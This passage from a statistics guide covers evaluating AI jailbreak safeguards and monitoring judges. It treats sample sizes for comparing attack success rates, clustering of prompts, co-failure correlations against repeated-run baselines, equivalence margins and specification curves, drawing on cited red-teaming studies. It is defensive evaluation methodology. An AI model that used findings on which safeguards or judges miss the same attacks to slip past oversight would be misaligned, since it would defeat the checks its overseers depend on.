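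$$n = \frac{\left(z_{\alpha/2}\sqrt{\psi} + z_\beta\sqrt{\psi - \delta^2}\right)^2}{\delta^2}.$$

For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, $z_{\alpha/2} = 1.96$ and $z_\beta = 0.842$. If 10% of inputs breach only A and 5% breach only B, then $\psi = 0.15$ and $\delta = 0.05$, so

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{0.15} + 0.842\sqrt{0.1475}\right)^2}{0.05^2} \approx 470.$$

With 100 inputs, the power would be only about 25%, so most such experiments would show no significant difference even though B's ASR is 5 points lower.

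The same gap is harder to detect when the safeguards' results differ on more inputs. If 20% of inputs breached only A and 15% only B, the evaluator would need about 1,100 inputs. Testing the safeguards on separate inputs also requires more inputs, about 1,250 for each safeguard if the ASRs are 30% and 25%. Correcting for multiple comparisons increases the number too. Ten pairwise tests, each at a threshold of 0.005, would need about 800 shared inputs rather than 470.

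Repeating runs on the same inputs can partly replace new inputs. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, divides the variance of the paired difference into a part that comes from the choice of inputs, $\omega^2$, and a part that comes from chance variation between runs, $\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2$. With $K$ runs of each safeguard on each input,

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2\left(\omega^2 + (\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2)/K\right)}{\delta^2}.$$

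In the example the total variance is 0.1475, and this slightly different approximation gives 463 inputs for a single run. If 0.0475 of the variance comes from the inputs and 0.10 from chance, running each safeguard five times on each input would reduce the requirement to about 210 inputs, but no number of runs could reduce it below about 150. The five-run design needs about 2,100 runs in total, compared with 926 for the single-run design, so it makes sense only when good inputs are scarcer than computing time. Repeated runs of a deterministic classifier provide no new information.

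Miller advises against lowering a model's temperature just to make its replies less random. If breach probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a temperature of zero turns each one into either 0 or 1, the variance between inputs rises from 1/12 to 1/4. Repeated runs cannot remove that variance. Lowering the temperature also means the evaluator is no longer testing the system that users will have.

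(Miller also suggests that new evaluations contain at least 1,000 questions, based on an example that comes to 969. The example has an arithmetic slip. Two scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 with a correlation of 0.5 have a difference with variance 1/12, not 1/9, which brings the answer down to 727.)

### How clustering raises the number

The 470 inputs have to be independent. If an evaluator writes $m$ prompts for each harmful request, the total has to grow by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$, the design effect. $\rho$ is the correlation between the A-minus-B differences of prompts from the same request. It can be smaller than the correlation between the breaches, because pairing removes the difficulty that affects both safeguards equally. The table assumes $\rho = 0.1$.

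| Prompts per request | Requests needed | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 469 | 469 |
| 5 | 132 | 660 |
| 10 | 90 | 900 |
| 50 | 56 | 2,800 |
| 100 | 52 | 5,200 |

Beyond about ten prompts per request, adding more prompts barely reduces the number of requests needed. Even with unlimited prompts, the evaluator would still need 47 requests, because $k$ requests can never give more precision than $k/\rho$ independent inputs.

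Miller measured the effect of clustering on ordinary language-model tests. On MGSM, which contains 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, accounting for clustering made the standard error of a model's score 1.9 times as large. Achieving the precision implied by a calculation that ignores clustering would take about 3.5 times as many problems. Translating one problem into ten languages resembles disguising one harmful request in ten ways, so evaluators of safeguards should expect a similar effect.

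### Why 100 requests were too few to stratify

A stratified test of co-failure needs its own calculation of what it can detect. To estimate this for Alotaibi and colleagues, with 100 requests in about six difficulty groups, suppose there are six groups of 16. Each safeguard fails on 8 of 16 requests in the two middle groups, 14 of 16 in two groups that are easy for the attacker, and 2 of 16 in two hard groups. The variance formula of the CMH test gives 1.07 for each middle group and 0.20 for each of the others, a total of 2.95. The standard error of the log common odds ratio is then about $1/\sqrt{2.95} = 0.58$.

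An estimated odds ratio of 1 would therefore have a 95% interval from about 0.3 to 3.1. The true odds ratio within groups would have to be about 5 for the test to have 80% power. The stratified ratios that Alotaibi and colleagues tabulate run from 0.7 to 4.3, excluding the fragile ratio of 159 for the two probes. The improbable-text filter and the refusal-encouraging prompt, for example, had a ratio of 3.95 and a p-value of 0.06, which is compatible with no association and with a strong one. Detecting an odds ratio of 2 would take about 530 requests with the same spread of difficulty.

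### The repeated-run baseline

A correlation between two safeguards' failures is hard to interpret unless we know how strongly two runs of the same attack correlate without a safeguard. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked undefended Vicuna-7B three times with different random numbers. The correlation in which requests were breached was 0.658, 0.637 and 0.564 for the three pairs of runs, with a mean of 0.620.

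The fifteen pairs of safeguards that exclude the guard model had correlations from 0.488 to 0.646. Five were above the baseline, and the largest excess was 0.026, for the two probes. The three baseline values cover a range of 0.094, and a typical 95% interval for one pair's correlation was 0.34 wide. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish any of these pairs' correlations from the correlation between two attacks on a model with no safeguard. Without the baseline, someone who saw the 0.646 would probably have concluded that the two probes share a blind spot.

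Inconsistent grading explains little of the gap between the baseline and 1. When Alotaibi and Ahmed had the same replies graded twice, the two sets of labels correlated at 0.926. Most of the disagreement between runs therefore comes from chance variation in the attack.

Two runs are not enough to estimate a baseline. On Llama-2, the first two runs had a correlation of 0.504, and no pair of safeguards had a higher correlation, which seemed to confirm the result from Vicuna-7B. The third run had correlations of 0.237 and 0.171 with the first two. This lowered the mean to 0.304, and eight pairs of safeguards exceeded it. The baseline was too unstable to support either conclusion. The baseline also depends on the attacker. It was 0.296 with the language-model attacker on Vicuna-7B, so evaluators have to measure it again for each attack and each target.

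Safeguards can share a weakness even when the correlation between their breaches is below the baseline. Suppose half of all requests breach the undefended model with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.1. Two undefended runs then have a correlation of 0.64. Add two filters that each block half of the requests, regardless of difficulty. If the filters choose which requests to block independently, 25% of requests pass both, and the correlation between breaches is 0.21. If their choices overlap so that 40% pass both, the correlation is 0.54. The overlap is a shared weakness, but the correlation is still below the baseline of 0.64. The baseline is most useful for safeguards that let most attacks through, as five of the seven did on Vicuna-7B. For safeguards that block many attacks, the evaluator should also check which inputs each one blocks.

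### The undefended arm on shared prompts

When every safeguard receives the same prompts, comparing each one with the undefended arm shows whether it changed anything. Alotaibi and Ahmed's results for the 800 pooled prompts on Vicuna-7B are below.

| Safeguard | Prompts blocked | Breach rate | $\phi$ with undefended arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improbable-text filter | 0 | 73.5% | 1.000 |
| Early-layer probe | 0 | 73.5% | 1.000 |
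| Odd-token statistic | 7 | 72.8% | 0.981 |
| Middle-layer probe | 30 | 71.1% | 0.942 |
| Refusal-encouraging prompt | 0 | 71.3% | 0.645 |
| Perturbation aggregator | 0 | 57.0% | 0.440 |
| Guard model | 786 | 1.4% | 0.071 |

The filter and the early-layer probe have a correlation of 1 because neither changed any reply, as the first two rows show. Similar reasoning covers most of the other pairs. If safeguard A changes no replies, its breaches are the same as the undefended model's, so its correlation with safeguard B equals B's correlation with the undefended model. In 18 of the 21 pairs, at most one safeguard altered how the target's reply was produced. For all 18, the smaller of the two values in the last column predicts the pair's correlation to within 0.04. The other three pairs matched the refusal-encouraging prompt, the aggregator and the guard model with one another, and their correlations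 were below the prediction by at most 0.055. The 21 correlations therefore contained little more information than the seven figures above.

The breach rate alone is not enough for this check. With the refusal-encouraging prompt, the rate is close to the undefended one, but the correlation of 0.645 means that many outcomes changed. The figures imply that about 66 prompts breached only the undefended model and about 48 breached only the defended one. Some of those changes come from random variation in replies and grading, but Alotaibi and Ahmed could not measure how many because they ran this shared-prompt test only once.

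### When a non-significant result is not equivalence

A test may find no significant difference only because it has too few inputs. To claim that two safeguards are equivalent, the evaluator has to choose in advance a margin within which a difference would not matter, then show that the difference lies inside it. Under the usual method, the evaluator declares equivalence only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference falls within the margin. This amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against each end of the margin.

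Yang found no significant association between the rule layer and any judge, but could not show independence because the intervals for the odds ratio extended outside the planned margin of 0.5 to 2.

| Rule layer paired with | Odds ratio | 90% interval | Upper limit divided by lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.2 | 0.31 to 10.02 | 32 |
| Haiku | 1.2 | 0.56 to 2.32 | 4.1 |
| Opus | 0.9 | 0.37 to 1.79 | 4.8 |
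| Sonnet | 0.7 | 0.36 to 1.35 | 3.8 |

The margin runs from 0.5 to 2, a factor of 4. Three of the four intervals span a larger factor, so they could not have fitted inside it. Sonnet's interval is narrow enough but extends below 0.5. When "review" counts as a miss, Sonnet's interval runs from 0.51 to 1.59 and fits ($p = 0.046$), but the result is not significant after Holm's correction for four tests ($p = 0.184$). By a rough calculation, an 80% chance of showing that the rules and Opus are independent to within a factor of 2 would require about 1,600 dangerous actions, nearly three times Yang's 560.

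All four pairs with the rule layer passed Yang's other test, which required a $\phi$ between −0.30 and 0.30. The control pair, GPT-5.5 and Sonnet, also passed, which disqualified that margin because the two clearly fail together. Yang had taken the 0.30 from Alotaibi and colleagues, who found correlations of at least 0.30 among safeguards that each failed on between 35% and 68% of requests, but it did not transfer to judges that rarely miss. Anyone planning an equivalence test can include a similar control, which requires no new data if two safeguards in the existing data clearly fail together.

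A difference can be statistically significant and still small enough to count as equivalence. In Gringras's study, a scaffold that let the model alternate between reasoning and simple tools lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 points, with a 90% interval from −1.19 to −0.30. The interval excludes zero, so there probably is an effect, but it also lies well within the registered equivalence margin of 2 points. A second scaffold, in which another copy of the model criticises the first answer, also had an average effect of −0.8 points and was equivalent within that margin. However, its effect on individual models ranged from −3.9 points for GPT-5.2 to +3.8 for Llama 4, so the average result did not establish equivalence for a developer using either of those models.

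Narrow margins require many inputs. If 15% of inputs breach exactly one of two equally good safeguards, it takes about 510 inputs to show that their ASRs are within 5 percentage points of each other, and about 3,200 to show that they are within 2.

### Reporting more than one analysis

Even a careful plan contains choices that another evaluator could reasonably have made differently. The report should label the planned analysis as the main one and present the alternatives beside it. For co-failure, these could include no grouping, grouping by a fixed property such as topic or collection, and grouping by more than one measure of difficulty. They should not include an analysis that the diagram rules out, such as grouping by whether the target refused, because it measures something different.

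Two pairs from Yang's data show what such a table can reveal. The counts and odds ratios below follow from Yang's published figures.

| | Haiku + Opus | Rules + GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Joint misses, "review" as a catch (expected if independent) | 29 (6.2) | 2 (1.1) |
| Joint misses, "review" as a miss (expected if independent) | 35 (8.3) | 10 (7.7) |
| Odds ratio, "review" as a catch | 15.2 | 2.2 |
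| Odds ratio, "review" as a miss | 15.0 | 1.4 |
| Odds ratio within collections, "review" as a catch | 12.8 | 4.0 |

Haiku and Opus miss the same actions far more often than expected by chance in every row. The odds ratio for the rules and GPT-5.5 ranges from 1.4 to 4.0 across the rows, so reporting only one value would overstate the precision of the data.

The choice of inputs should be treated the same way. Yang uses a scale on which 0 means that two safeguards' misses overlap as much as their miss rates allow and 1 means that the misses are independent. When "review" counts as a miss, the rule layer paired with a judge scored between 0.86 and 1.10 on the three main collections, and between 0.87 and 1.18 when Yang collected the verdicts of three judges again with fixed model versions. On the risky code snippets from another team, the pairs scored only 0.43 to 0.49. A developer who plans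 to rely on the near-independence needs to know that it held when the model versions changed but not when the inputs did.

A specification curve applies this idea to many choices at once. The evaluator lists the defensible options for each choice, runs every combination and plots the estimates in order. Gringras did this with 18 combinations of benchmarks, models and ways of handling unreadable answers. The study's third scaffold splits a question into parts, answers them separately and merges the answers. This scaffold had a significant effect in all 18 combinations, and the main estimate was a 7.3-point drop in safe answers. Leaving out Claude Opus 4.6, which had helped build the test software, reduced the drop to 5.6 points.

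The result for the scaffold with the critic was much less stable. The main analysis found a small but significant decline, yet 74.2% of a broader set of 384 analyses found a significant improvement. The mix of benchmarks may partly explain this. The critic raised scores by 4.1 points on a truthfulness benchmark and 2.1 on a sycophancy benchmark, so the overall decline must come from the other two, and the sign of the average depends on how much weight each benchmark gets. The 74.2% is not the probability that the scaffold improves safety, because all 384 analyses reuse the same answers and some are more defensible than others. The curve is useful because it shows that the direction of the effect depends on the analysis, so the evaluator should go back and examine each benchmark separately.

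A specification curve covers only the choices the evaluator varied. Gringras listed 29 choices in the plan and expected between 1,000 and 2,000 combinations, but the broader curve varied only nine choices. Scoring refusals by searching for refusal phrases, instead of using the language-model judge, would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings. If the budget allows only a few alternative analyses, a second grader should be among them.

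### Questions for judging a published comparison

| Question | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Which attacks do the rates describe? | The test set contains only prompts that had already breached one of the safeguards. |
| Is one safeguard simply stricter? | The study gives ASRs without false refusal rates. |
| How often does the target fail on its own? | There is no undefended arm, or its ASR is close to zero. |
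| How many independent requests are there? | Thousands of prompts come from a handful of requests, and the error bars treat every prompt as separate. |
| How often did the safeguards disagree? | The study reports two ASRs and a p-value but not the discordant counts. |
| How strongly would two runs with no safeguard agree? | A correlation between failures appears without a baseline, or with one from only two runs. |
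| Could the groups reveal an association? | In most groups, one of the safeguards always fails or always holds. |
| Does "no difference" have a margin? | The words "equivalent" or "independent" rest on a p-value above 0.05. |
| Would another reasonable analysis agree? | The study uses one grader, one scoring rule and one measure of difficulty, and lists no departures from a plan. |
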